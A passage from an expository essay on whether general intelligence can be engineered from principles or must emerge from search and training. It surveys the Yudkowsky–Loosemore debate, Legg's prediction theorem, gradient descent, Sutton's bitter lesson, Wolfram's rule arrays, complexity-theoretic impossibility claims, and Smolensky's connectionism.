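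Yudkowsky also reversed Loosemore's comparison with the Ptolemaic astronomers and their epicycles, or circles upon circles. He argued that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, not because they are easier to calculate. If planets moved in ellipses but ellipses were too hard to compute, astronomers would have to use circles, but they would choose better circles if they knew about the ellipses. In this version, Bayesian probability is the ellipse, and the circles are the approximations that a real machine has to use because they take less computation.

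Loosemore replied that he was making the same sort of appeal to simplicity and elegance as Copernicus. Copernicus had also assumed circular motion, needed at least as many circles as Ptolemy's followers, and could not point to any observation they couldn't explain, so simplicity and elegance were his only arguments. Loosemore objected that the whole Bayesian approach required a working mind to be an exception among adaptive systems. He had never claimed that some situation would defeat an infinitely large Bayesian computer.

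Yudkowsky and Loosemore each had a point about a different question. Yudkowsky's ellipse defines a good answer, so a builder can use it to tell which of two approximations is better. It doesn't help predict which approximation will keep working in a machine that has to form its own concepts, which is where Loosemore expected trouble. Yudkowsky conceded something here, recalling that he had snorted at a "robot" described by the Bayesian physicist E. T. Jaynes because it came with its hypotheses already formulated. A measure of success is also just as useful to people who find their designs by trial and error. Language models, for example, are usually trained by scoring the probability they gave to the word that actually came next. This is a Bayesian sort of measure, but a model can score well on it without anyone understanding how the model works.

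### Indispensable parts with a known job

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) still described intelligence as complex, with many subsystems that depend on one another. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would yield all the rest. He compared removing a subsystem to removing a person's heart, which stops the whole system rather than leaving a less efficient human.

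The heart is indispensable, but its function isn't opaque. Physiologists know that it pumps blood, so a surgeon can stop it for an hour or two while a machine made of tubes and rollers does the pumping. A mind might likewise fail if it lost any one of its parts, and yet engineers might be able to discover what each part does and find another way to do it. Loosemore's conclusion requires some parts to be opaque as well as necessary, and interdependence alone does not make them opaque.

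Yudkowsky's method was to find out what a part does before replacing it with a simpler process. Early AI researchers had skipped the first step when they left out the senses, assuming that intelligence could do without them. Yudkowsky thought engineers would inevitably simplify the human design but should do so with "a healthy dose of anxiety". One of his examples is a brain region that helps people recognise faces. A builder might omit it as a human peculiarity, but evidence from patients with brain damage suggested that it also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise of any kind. The example would also suit Loosemore's argument, except that in this case someone could explain what the overlooked part did.

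Yudkowsky also explained why an AI need not retrace our evolution. If an eye required five independent genes, each present in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Natural selection can therefore add a part only if it is useful alongside parts that are already common. A designer can plan several parts together, so they might begin with a crude but complete mind and refine it later.

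In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objected to the other side's description of intelligence as "an emergent phenomenon" because learning this doesn't help people predict anything new about minds. He accepted the statement that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because a specific theory explains how it does. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* fairly objects that the word does convey something, namely that the whole has a property its parts lack, but this is little help to someone trying to build intelligence.

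In 2005 Yudkowsky asked for one technical result about complex systems that would allow better-than-random guesses about something observable. Phil Goetz, another subscriber to the mailing list, suggested what such results might look like. One was that the importance of a system's goals follows a power law, with a few major goals and many minor ones. Another was that the balance between exploring new hypotheses and exploiting confirmed ones has two critical values, which separate static, dynamic and unstable behaviour. Yudkowsky called these decent examples, though Goetz had made them up. Loosemore would not supply real ones, because he thought the request showed that Yudkowsky had missed his argument. The complex systems problem does imply something observable, that tidy designs will stall as they grow, but it offers very little guidance on what to build instead.

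### Whether anyone can guarantee an AI's goals

For Yudkowsky's circle, safety was the main reason to design from principles. Michael Wilson explained the position in twelve points on 20 September 2005. He conceded to Loosemore that the brain is a complex system and that it was entirely possible to build an AI by "emergence", given enough computing power, neuroscience or luck. But he considered this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. He argued that an AI's goals will change unpredictably unless the builder strongly constrains how they develop. He added that people who are confident something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong.

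Wilson wanted proof only that an AI's goals would stay within certain bounds, not a prediction of what it would think or do. He was happy to have all kinds of complexity within those bounds. If such proof turned out to be impossible, he would go ahead with the best uncertain methods, perhaps after finding ways to enhance human intelligence.

Loosemore had already written on 7 September that if the AGI systems that actually work are complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one of them will be friendly, and looking for such guarantees is a waste of time. He accepted that there might be other signs of friendliness.

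The Game of Life shows that his conclusion does not follow. No procedure can decide, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead on the next step, so nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per step. Anyone can therefore guarantee that a region a thousand cells from the nearest live cell will stay empty for the next 999 steps, whatever the pattern does. Wilson made the general point that a system can be complex in some respects and not in others. A builder has to check only one program, and can write it to be easy to check, so it does not matter that no method can check every possible program.

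The guarantee in Life is easy to prove because it follows directly from what a cell can do to its neighbours, whereas an AI's overall aim is not a property of any single part. Wilson hoped to get round this by building the system out of rational components and restricting how they interact, so that every combination of them would be rational too. This is difficult because components that each reason correctly can still produce a wrong answer together. Suppose two components receive the same witness statement, which is four times as likely if some claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, each correctly concludes that the odds are 4 to 1. If the system then combines their answers as though they came from separate evidence, it gets 16 to 1, which is overconfident. To prevent this, the framework would have to track where every belief came from, which takes a lot of computing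 resources in a mind with millions of beliefs.

Wilson acknowledged that his theory looked feasible for machines with unlimited computing power, but that he was still looking for a version a real machine could run. The powerful techniques he knew, such as genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own structure, were difficult or impossible to use under his constraints. He believed he had found acceptable replacements, but said this was only his personal opinion. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody has verified their goals in Wilson's sense. Loosemore was wrong to rule guarantees out, but Wilson never showed how to get one. The need for verifiable goals is a reason to want a principled design, but it isn't evidence that such a design exists.

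### What the genome has room for

The size of the human genome is better evidence. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording just one bit about each synapse would take more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Recording where each synapse leads would take about 37 bits, enough to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, so the full wiring list would be some 600,000 times the size of the genome.

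The human genome holds 750 megabytes, too little for a wiring diagram of the brain's 100 trillion connections. It can hold only rules for growing a brain and adjusting it through experience, and these must share the space with instructions for the rest of the body. An engineer who discovered the rules could ignore the individual connections.

But 750 megabytes is a rather high upper limit, equivalent to a program of 15 million lines at fifty characters a line. The program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Genes work because the chemistry of living cells turns them into proteins and tissue, so anyone who wanted to run the same rules on a computer would also have to supply that chemistry or a substitute.

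A short program can also have results that nobody can foresee. The rule of the Game of Life, for example, takes only eighteen bits. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* applies this idea to the whole universe, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. If the laws of physics fit into about 500 bits, a program of about that length could, with unlimited memory, generate the universe and every civilisation in it. By this measure the Earth is far more complex than the universe that contains it, because a program that printed only the Earth would also need directions for finding it.

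So the genome limits how much there is to write down, but not how many steps someone must work through to see what the rules produce, or how hard the rules are to find. Even a core of 1,000 bits would be one of 2^1000 possible programs of that length, and 2^1000 has 302 digits. An opaque mechanism may also be tiny. The "three" in Life's rule for dead cells takes only a few bits, and gliders depend on it. The genome argument does show that nobody has to copy a brain synapse by synapse, but Loosemore never advised that.

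### A simple core in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, extends the argument by considering what the genome's rules build. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he estimates that well over 90% of the human brain's volume runs algorithms that learn during a person's lifetime, while the genome more or less hardcodes the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. If he is right, learning enough about the brain to build something like it is much easier than understanding the brain. Byrnes compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, and the harder one to also being able to explain everything inside the trained network, down to the physics of its chips.

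By 2025 Byrnes was arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. People used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. He expects the algorithm to need little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card, and he does not expect large language models ever to become a substitute for it.

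Nobody has found the algorithm. By Byrnes's own account, there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are still toy models after decades of work and billions of dollars. He answers that some ideas are simple in hindsight but take a long time to find, such as the framework for reasoning about cause and effect that Judea Pearl and others worked out after decades of confusion. That explains how a simple core could have escaped notice, but it isn't a reason to think one exists. For that, he relies on the genome and the uniformity of the cortex. Uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the repeated unit, of which the cortex has 100 million copies, may itself contain a mechanism that nobody can make sense of.

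Some researchers with similar views place the complexity elsewhere, in training signals, the quantities that a learner tries to raise or lower. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the surprises still to come from neuroscience concern these signals. Adam Marblestone made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, saying that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple signals and has neglected very specific ones. If evolution gave the brain many specific signals, its learning algorithm could be simple even if what it learns to pursue is complex. Byrnes also thinks these signals matter, and expects that an AI with the brain's learning algorithm but different signals would lack human inclinations such as friendship and respect for norms.

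People who think intelligence is understandable disagree about whether it is simple. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought the search for a single essence of intelligence was central to AI's past failures. Byrnes believes the cortex contains something close to such an essence and that researchers will eventually find it, although he hopes they don't until there is a much better plan for making the resulting AI safe. Researchers would need to copy only the cortex's learning algorithm, without reproducing individual cells or anything a particular brain has learned.

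### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) answered a precise version of the question of whether a simple core could learn everything. Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is its Kolmogorov complexity.

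Solomonoff's method can learn any sequence that a program can generate, but no program can carry out the method itself. Legg showed that every predictor a computer can run fails completely on some sequence, which is constructed by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence it fails on starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the result is 101010…, an obvious pattern on which it is wrong every time. A better predictor would learn this pattern, but the same construction produces another sequence on which that predictor gets every digit wrong.

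A program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, which takes only a few extra instructions. The sequence is therefore never much more complex than the predictor. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity greater than n. So p's own complexity, K(p), must be greater than n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. Legg also proved that some predictor of hardly more than n bits can learn all these sequences. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant are enough.

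The ideal is elegant, but the theorem proves that no short program can be as general. Yudkowsky's measure therefore does not provide a blueprint for building intelligence.

Legg's other main result is a limit on what can be proved about predictors. Any consistent system of axioms that is rich enough to express the statement "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n" cannot prove any such statement beyond a certain n, although some of them are true. To see why, suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one for a given n, and then prints the predictor. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about 10 bits to write when n is 1,000. If the search succeeded for a large enough n, the program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no short description, so the search must fail. Legg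 estimated that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Loosemore drew a similar conclusion about AI from the complex systems problem.

This supports Loosemore's case less than it might seem to, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which, once n is large enough, some program can produce the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps. It is hard to think of anything an AI would encounter that doesn't meet this condition. But the predictor is far too slow to use. To guess the next digit after seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so a single guess after 100 digits takes about 6 × 10^60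 steps. A simple core is therefore possible for all practical purposes if it has unlimited time, but Legg's results do not settle how simple a fast one could be.

These results also concern predictors that learn every sequence up to some level. No educated adult can do that, and general intelligence in the ordinary sense does not require it. The result about proof does not rule out what Wilson wanted, because it limits proofs about how much a predictor can learn, not proofs about what an AI is trying to achieve.

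The bound applies to a predictor before it has seen any data. A short program that looks only for repetition can learn a repeating string a million bits long, and will then contain a million bits that nobody wrote. For the hardest sequences, a predictor needs information that it cannot get by observing them, so somebody has to build that information in. But complexity alone does not bring ability. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* about a similar limit on programs that try to tell whether other programs will halt. Adding random bits to a program makes it more complex but no better at mathematics.

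By the earlier arithmetic, a person inherits at most 6 billion bits from the genome, while an adult's synapses could hold thousands of times as much. If people acquire most of what makes them intelligent, a builder may need only a good enough learner and a lot of experience to train it on. Any opaque mechanisms could arise during training, without anyone designing or copying them.

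## The case for letting search and training find the complexity

Many AI researchers accept that a mind is too complex to design piece by piece, but they don't think this means AI must copy the human mind. They want to set up a process that finds the necessary complexity.

### Goertzel's simple parts

Ben Goertzel held a version of this view long before neural networks dominated AI. In *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997), he described the mind as a population of small processes that recognise and form patterns. He called these processes magicians because they create new magicians by acting on one another. Some have "antimagicians" that can annihilate them.

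A group of magicians can last even though each member soon perishes. If A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B, then whenever one perishes, the other two make it again. Goertzel saw thoughts, feelings and beliefs as self-renewing groups of this kind. To form a working mind, the groups must organise themselves into what he called the dual network, which is both a hierarchy and a web of associations. The web of associations is memory, and the hierarchy handles perception and action. For example, the hierarchy turns the idea of throwing a ball into a plan for each part of the body, and then into commands to individual muscles.

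The designer of such a system writes rules for magicians, and the beliefs and the dual network are supposed to emerge from those rules. Goertzel acknowledged that this depends on the "crucial assumption" that the dual network can sustain itself under them. He also thought the network would break down if creating new forms outweighed preserving old ones, or the reverse. Since that balance is a property of the whole population of magicians, a designer would probably have to find it by experiment.

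In 2004 Goertzel was applying the same idea to an AI system called Novamente. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had advised making theories of mind as complex as possible, for fear of leaving something out. Goertzel disagreed, and wanted the simplest design from which all the phenomena of mind would emerge. J. Andrew Rogers, a chemical engineer by training, replied that nobody can justify leaving something out of a model until they have a good model of the system. He preferred to start with everything that might matter and reduce it systematically.

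Goertzel did not claim that he could foresee what his rules would produce. Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, quotes Goertzel's definition of unpredictable emergence as behaviour that people could in principle predict from the parts, but only through an extremely difficult computation. Loosemore started from a premise close to this, but he thought the search for missing mechanisms would take forever even if it needed only a billionth of the effort evolution had spent.

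### What a gradient changes

Loosemore compared the search to working through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms from the first page. Someone searching this way tries one mechanism at a time and, when one fails, learns only that it failed.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training usually starts with random parameters and measures the network's error on some examples. Backpropagation then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. If the next unit's output rises three times as fast as a parameter, and the error rises twice as fast as that output, the parameter's slope is six. Because backpropagation starts from the error and reuses its results as it works backwards, it takes only a few times as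 much computation as running the network once, whereas testing a billion parameters separately would take a billion runs.

Suppose a design consists of n yes-or-no choices, only one combination works, and a failed trial provides no information about which choices were wrong. Blind search then takes about 2^(n−1) trials on average. For 100 choices, that is about 6 × 10^29 trials, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion trials per second.

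Now suppose that a partly right design has a smaller error than a completely wrong one. Each choice becomes a number w between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), and the error is the sum of (w − t)^2 over all the choices, where t is the right answer, 0 or 1. The searcher does not know t but can obtain the slope of the error for each w, which is 2(w − t). If every w starts at 0.5, the slope is −1 where the right answer is yes and +1 where it is no. Subtracting half of each slope from its w makes every choice correct in one step.

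| Choices | Blind search, average trials | One change at a time, most trials needed | Gradient descent, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 512 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^29 | 101 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^300 | 1,001 | 1 |

This example is an easy case for the gradient because each choice affects the error separately. When parameters interact, the best value of one depends on the others, so training takes many small steps and may end at a design that no small change improves.

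The gradient can also be useless. Suppose a design fails completely unless all 100 choices are right, like a combination lock, and each choice has some probability of being right. The slope for a choice is the rate at which the chance of overall success rises with that choice's probability, and it equals the chance that the other 99 are right. If all the probabilities are one half, the slope is 2^−99, or less than 2 × 10^−30. No feasible number of trials would reveal such a small slope, so the searcher can only guess.

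An engineer who reasons from purposes would be defeated by a mechanism whose form gives no clue to its purpose. Training can still produce such a mechanism, even one that nobody understands, because it follows a gradient that depends only on whether a slight change reduces the error. But training will have trouble finding the mechanism if having part of it is no better than having none, as with the combination to a lock. Loosemore's objection therefore works if the missing part of a mind is like that.

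Training also weakens Loosemore's "I like cats" example, in which no amount of tuning could fix a design that stores truth values. Designers of a neural network don't have to decide in advance that any number represents truth. Large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so changing a network's parameters can change the kind of mechanism it contains. But people still choose the architecture, and a bad choice could rule out the mechanisms that work.

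### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argues from the history of AI that builders should rely on search and learning. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into their systems. This is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress eventually levels off. Then computing becomes cheaper, and a method based on search and learning overtakes those systems.

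The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision methods looked for edges and cylinders, but neural networks later did much better.

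Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Loosemore agreed that minds are this complex, but he advised researchers to copy human cognition, the result of evolution's search, instead of starting another search.

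Sutton thinks the contents of minds are complex because the outside world is, but in 2005 Loosemore placed the complexity in the learning mechanisms, which Sutton wants people to build. If a general learner needs opaque mechanisms to learn at all, the designers of meta-methods will face the complex systems problem themselves. They could search for learning methods too, but each trial might require training a whole system.

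Sutton's cases are good evidence against building in what experts believe about their own thinking. Loosemore gave a similar warning about tidy designs based on introspection. None of the systems that lost was a detailed copy of human cognition, so the cases give little evidence of how such a copy would perform. The tasks also had a fairly clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing speech correctly. General intelligence has no single such measure, although a builder may find a good enough substitute, such as predicting the next word.

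The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, and contrasted Sutton's view with attempts to design a specialised structure for computation. In practice, builders have combined the two approaches. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point in an image. People built that in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

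Sutton does not think language models complete this programme. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he regards them as roughly a quarter of intelligence. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

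### Wolfram's minimal models

Sutton's essay does not explain how training captures complexity that nobody understands. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, proposed an explanation in August 2024, based on systems simple enough to inspect. One of them is a rule array, a grid of black and white cells in which each row follows from the row above. As in the Game of Life, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. But each position in the grid can use a different rule, and the choice of rules plays the part of a network's parameters. Wolfram's first example allows two rules, which have numbers instead of names:

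- Rule 4 ("keep"): a cell becomes black only if it was black and both its neighbours were white.
- Rule 146 ("spread"): a cell becomes black if it was white and had exactly one black neighbour, or if it and both its neighbours were black.

Wolfram wanted a pattern that starts from one black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. He trained an array of rules by switching the rule at one random position, undoing the switch if it made the result worse, and repeating. This easily produced arrays that worked.

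An engineer could solve the problem by hand. If every position uses the keep rule, the black cell stays in place forever, and swapping in a single spread rule in its path at step 51 would kill it. Wolfram's training method usually didn't find this solution. In most of the arrays it found, the pattern behaved in a complicated way that happened to end at the right time.

A smaller version is easy to check by hand. The grid below is five cells wide, with permanent white beyond its edges, and the pattern has to last exactly three steps. In the grid, k marks the keep rule and s marks the spread rule.

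```
          tidy array              tangled array
          rules       cells       rules       cells
          A B C D E   A B C D E   A B C D E   A B C D E
start                 . . # . .               . . # . .
step 1    k k k k k   . . # . .   k s k s k   . # # # .
step 2    k k k k k   . . # . .   s k s k k   # . # . .
step 3    k k k k k   . . # . .   s k s s k   . . . # .
step 4    k k s k k   . . . . .   k k k s k   . . . . .
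```

In the tangled array, the pattern spreads to three cells, breaks into two pieces, leaves one new cell to the right of the centre, and then disappears. If a keep rule replaces the spread rule at B in step 1, the pattern is gone by step 2. But that spread rule only turns a cell black on the left, and by step 3 the only black cell is on the right. Somebody who knew only that the pattern had to last three steps would have no reason to put the rule there, which makes it a very small example of an opaque mechanism.

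The small grid has 20 positions and so 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible arrays. Of these, 132,384, or about one in eight, keep the pattern alive for exactly three steps. Only 256 of those keep the black cell in place until it vanishes. The other solutions outnumber these by more than 500 to one, so a search that isn't biased toward simple solutions will nearly always find one of the others.

Wolfram compares machine learning to building a wall out of whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks to fit. He argues that training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job. His account supports Loosemore's premise, because no one could briefly explain why the result works. But it counts against Loosemore's pessimism about search, because there are many adequate solutions and the search needs to find only one.

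The result also holds when every cell follows the same rule, as in Life, instead of each position having its own. Wolfram tested this in another experiment with cells that have three possible colours, for which there are 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, rules. Randomly changing one entry in the rule at a time led to rules whose patterns lasted exactly 40 steps. Wolfram also trained an array of two other rules to produce a pattern that lasts 30 steps. This took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array.

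When Wolfram trained arrays to compute a simple mathematical function, they soon got stuck if he always made the best single change. They came close to the function after 50,000 attempts when he instead accepted any random change that didn't make the result worse. Wolfram thinks irreducibility helps because its effects are random enough that there is almost always a way to get unstuck.

Lasting 50 steps is a far easier goal than general intelligence, and nobody knows what fraction of possible mechanisms would produce a mind. If that fraction is tiny and partly correct mechanisms perform no better than wrong ones, the abundance of mechanisms Wolfram describes will not help. Wolfram also expects training to struggle when a task requires reproducing one particular irreducible computation exactly, but he thinks many human-like tasks do not require this.

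This approach is a problem for people who want guarantees about an AI's goals, as Wilson did. Wolfram argues that we can know in advance what a system will do only if we keep its computation reducible, which means giving up much of its power. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because even in the Game of Life we can guarantee some things about a pattern without being able to predict the rest of its behavior. But training that selects only for performance does not favor systems that are easy to check.

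### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of what people do in various situations and use any learning method, present or future. They also grant that some program of manageable size generates human behaviour.

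Dr. Ingenia's task seems modest. The program only has to do slightly better than chance at choosing a behaviour that a person might show in the situation, and the learning method only has to produce such a program with some small probability. If it takes n bits to describe a situation, "slightly" means by at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d. With two possible behaviours, n = 1,000 and d = 1, 50.1% accuracy would be enough. The method must also be tractable, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

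The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Each sample in this problem is a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either some efficient program below a given size always gets the answer right, or no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which is true.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a tractable learning method. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
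3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one. If it beats chance by enough, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is very probably no such program.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future can only be "decoys", which will differ from people in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. They add that building one ability at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because building the pieces and combining them tractably would itself be a tractable way to build the whole.

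The proof fails at the second step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that learns from any samples that a fast process can generate. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on Hirahara's strings. The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to learn.

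Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the samples to those that a fast process can generate, but Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, because it still allows the output of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover the input. Human behaviour has much more structure than that. For example, a person's chess moves depend on the rules of chess.

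One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble data. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may become easier if the data include the steps they write down. The data might also include the algorithm as a computer program. Learning becomes impossible if the data leave out both the written steps and a secret key, but this is little evidence about whether a machine can learn to think like a person.

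Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, says that the proof does show, under standard assumptions, that some functions are unlearnable even though a fast process can generate samples of them. The assumptions are widely believed but unproven. Like Legg's theorem, this result rules out only a practical learner that can learn everything.

Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing human-level users of language were intractable, either the standard assumptions would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened here. This argument makes it hard to believe that minds are impossible to find, but it sets no useful limit on the time and computation required, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. Evolution also did not learn from samples of human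 behaviour, so its success does not show that a machine can learn from them.

If the proof had succeeded, it would also have undermined Loosemore's plan to fit models of cognition to psychological data, because the theorem is supposed to cover any method that works from samples of behaviour. Researchers would then have needed another source of information, such as the structure of the brain.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning will succeed. A learner needs suitable inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others, such as convolution for images. Guerzhoy acknowledged in 2024 that people might never find good ones for general intelligence. The human brain has a set that works, so even a builder who relies on training might have a reason to copy those biases.

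## The case that copying cognition at a higher level cannot work

Anyone who wants to copy the human mind, or just its biases, must choose a level of description at which to do it. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter and Paul Smolensky argued that copying only concepts leaves out the finer processes they depend on, which are what make thinking work. Both wanted to build those processes too. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that copying fails at every level, because nobody can model the brain well enough to engineer an equivalent.

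### Processes that are not thoughts

In the 19th century the mathematician George Boole tried to write down the laws of thought as a kind of algebra. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had a similar aim when they described thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence*, later republished as "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", Hofstadter (1982) argued that such laws do not hold at the level of thoughts. In his view, rules govern the small events beneath thoughts, and thoughts emerge from many such events, much as an ant colony's behaviour emerges from its ants.

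Herbert Simon said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than about 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother, and Hofstadter replied that it all happens in less. When a person sees someone across the street and thinks "that looks like Anna", she has not reached that thought by reasoning from earlier ones. A program that starts with such thoughts therefore leaves out the process that produces them.

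Hofstadter tried to build such processes. *Hofstadter's quest* (Dennett, 1996) describes an architecture in which many small mechanical processes run in parallel, partly at random, and explore several possibilities at once. The best-known program of this kind is Copycat, which Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" Most people answer iijjll, because they treat each pair as if it were one letter. Copycat has small routines that do things like detecting that two neighbouring letters match. It chooses at random which routine to run next, favouring those that follow up a promising find. The program settles on treating pairs as letters when enough small findings support that reading, without any single routine determining it.

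Hofstadter's argument shows that thoughts have causes that are not thoughts, but it does not show that someone building an AI has to copy those causes. A face-recognition program that works quite differently from the brain could pass the name "Anna" to a program that reasons with whole concepts. This design fails only if the finer processes keep affecting a concept after recognition has supplied it, and Smolensky argued that they do.

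### The cup of coffee

Smolensky distinguished intuition from consciously following rules. People put science and law into words so that many people can apply the knowledge, even with little experience, and check each other's conclusions. A novice cook following a recipe uses this kind of knowledge, and a description in terms of concepts may capture what the novice does. An experienced cook who senses that a sauce needs lemon doesn't need to share that knowledge, so there is little reason to expect it to take the form of sentences. Smolensky's view that descriptions in terms of concepts only approximate thinking therefore applies mainly to intuition. Recalling a fact, for example, looks like one step at the level of concepts but may consist of a great many numerical operations.

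His coffee example shows what a description in whole concepts leaves out. In it, a network represents a cup of coffee as a list of fine features, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. Subtracting the list for an empty cup leaves the part that stands for the coffee.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
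| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two features describe coffee only when it is in a cup. The same subtraction would leave dry brown grains for a can of coffee and beans on a branch for a coffee tree. These representations resemble one another, but they have no common core that could serve as the symbol for coffee everywhere. An ordinary symbolic program uses the same symbol, COFFEE, in every sentence. Copying human thinking with such symbols would lose the differences among these representations, and if Smolensky is right, those differences affect what people think of next.

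Even John McCarthy, a founder of the logic-based approach to AI, thought it well worth exploring the possibility that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, especially where intuition matters (*Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, 1987).

### Systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) gave the standard reply in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Human thought is systematic in this way, and the obvious explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that people can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore defended a "language of thought", made of symbols that combine according to rules. A network could perhaps learn to represent one of the two thoughts without the other. If its designers prevent this by making it store and rearrange symbols, the network is only the hardware for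 a symbolic mind, and the concept level has its own laws.

A network that represents a thought by adding the lists of numbers for the people in it cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), both thoughts are (4, 3). Smolensky's solution was to combine each person with a role. In the simplest version, the first two places in a longer list are for the lover and the last two are for the beloved, so "John loves Mary" is (1, 2, 3, 1) and "Mary loves John" is (3, 1, 1, 2). Any network that uses this method can represent both thoughts if it can represent either.

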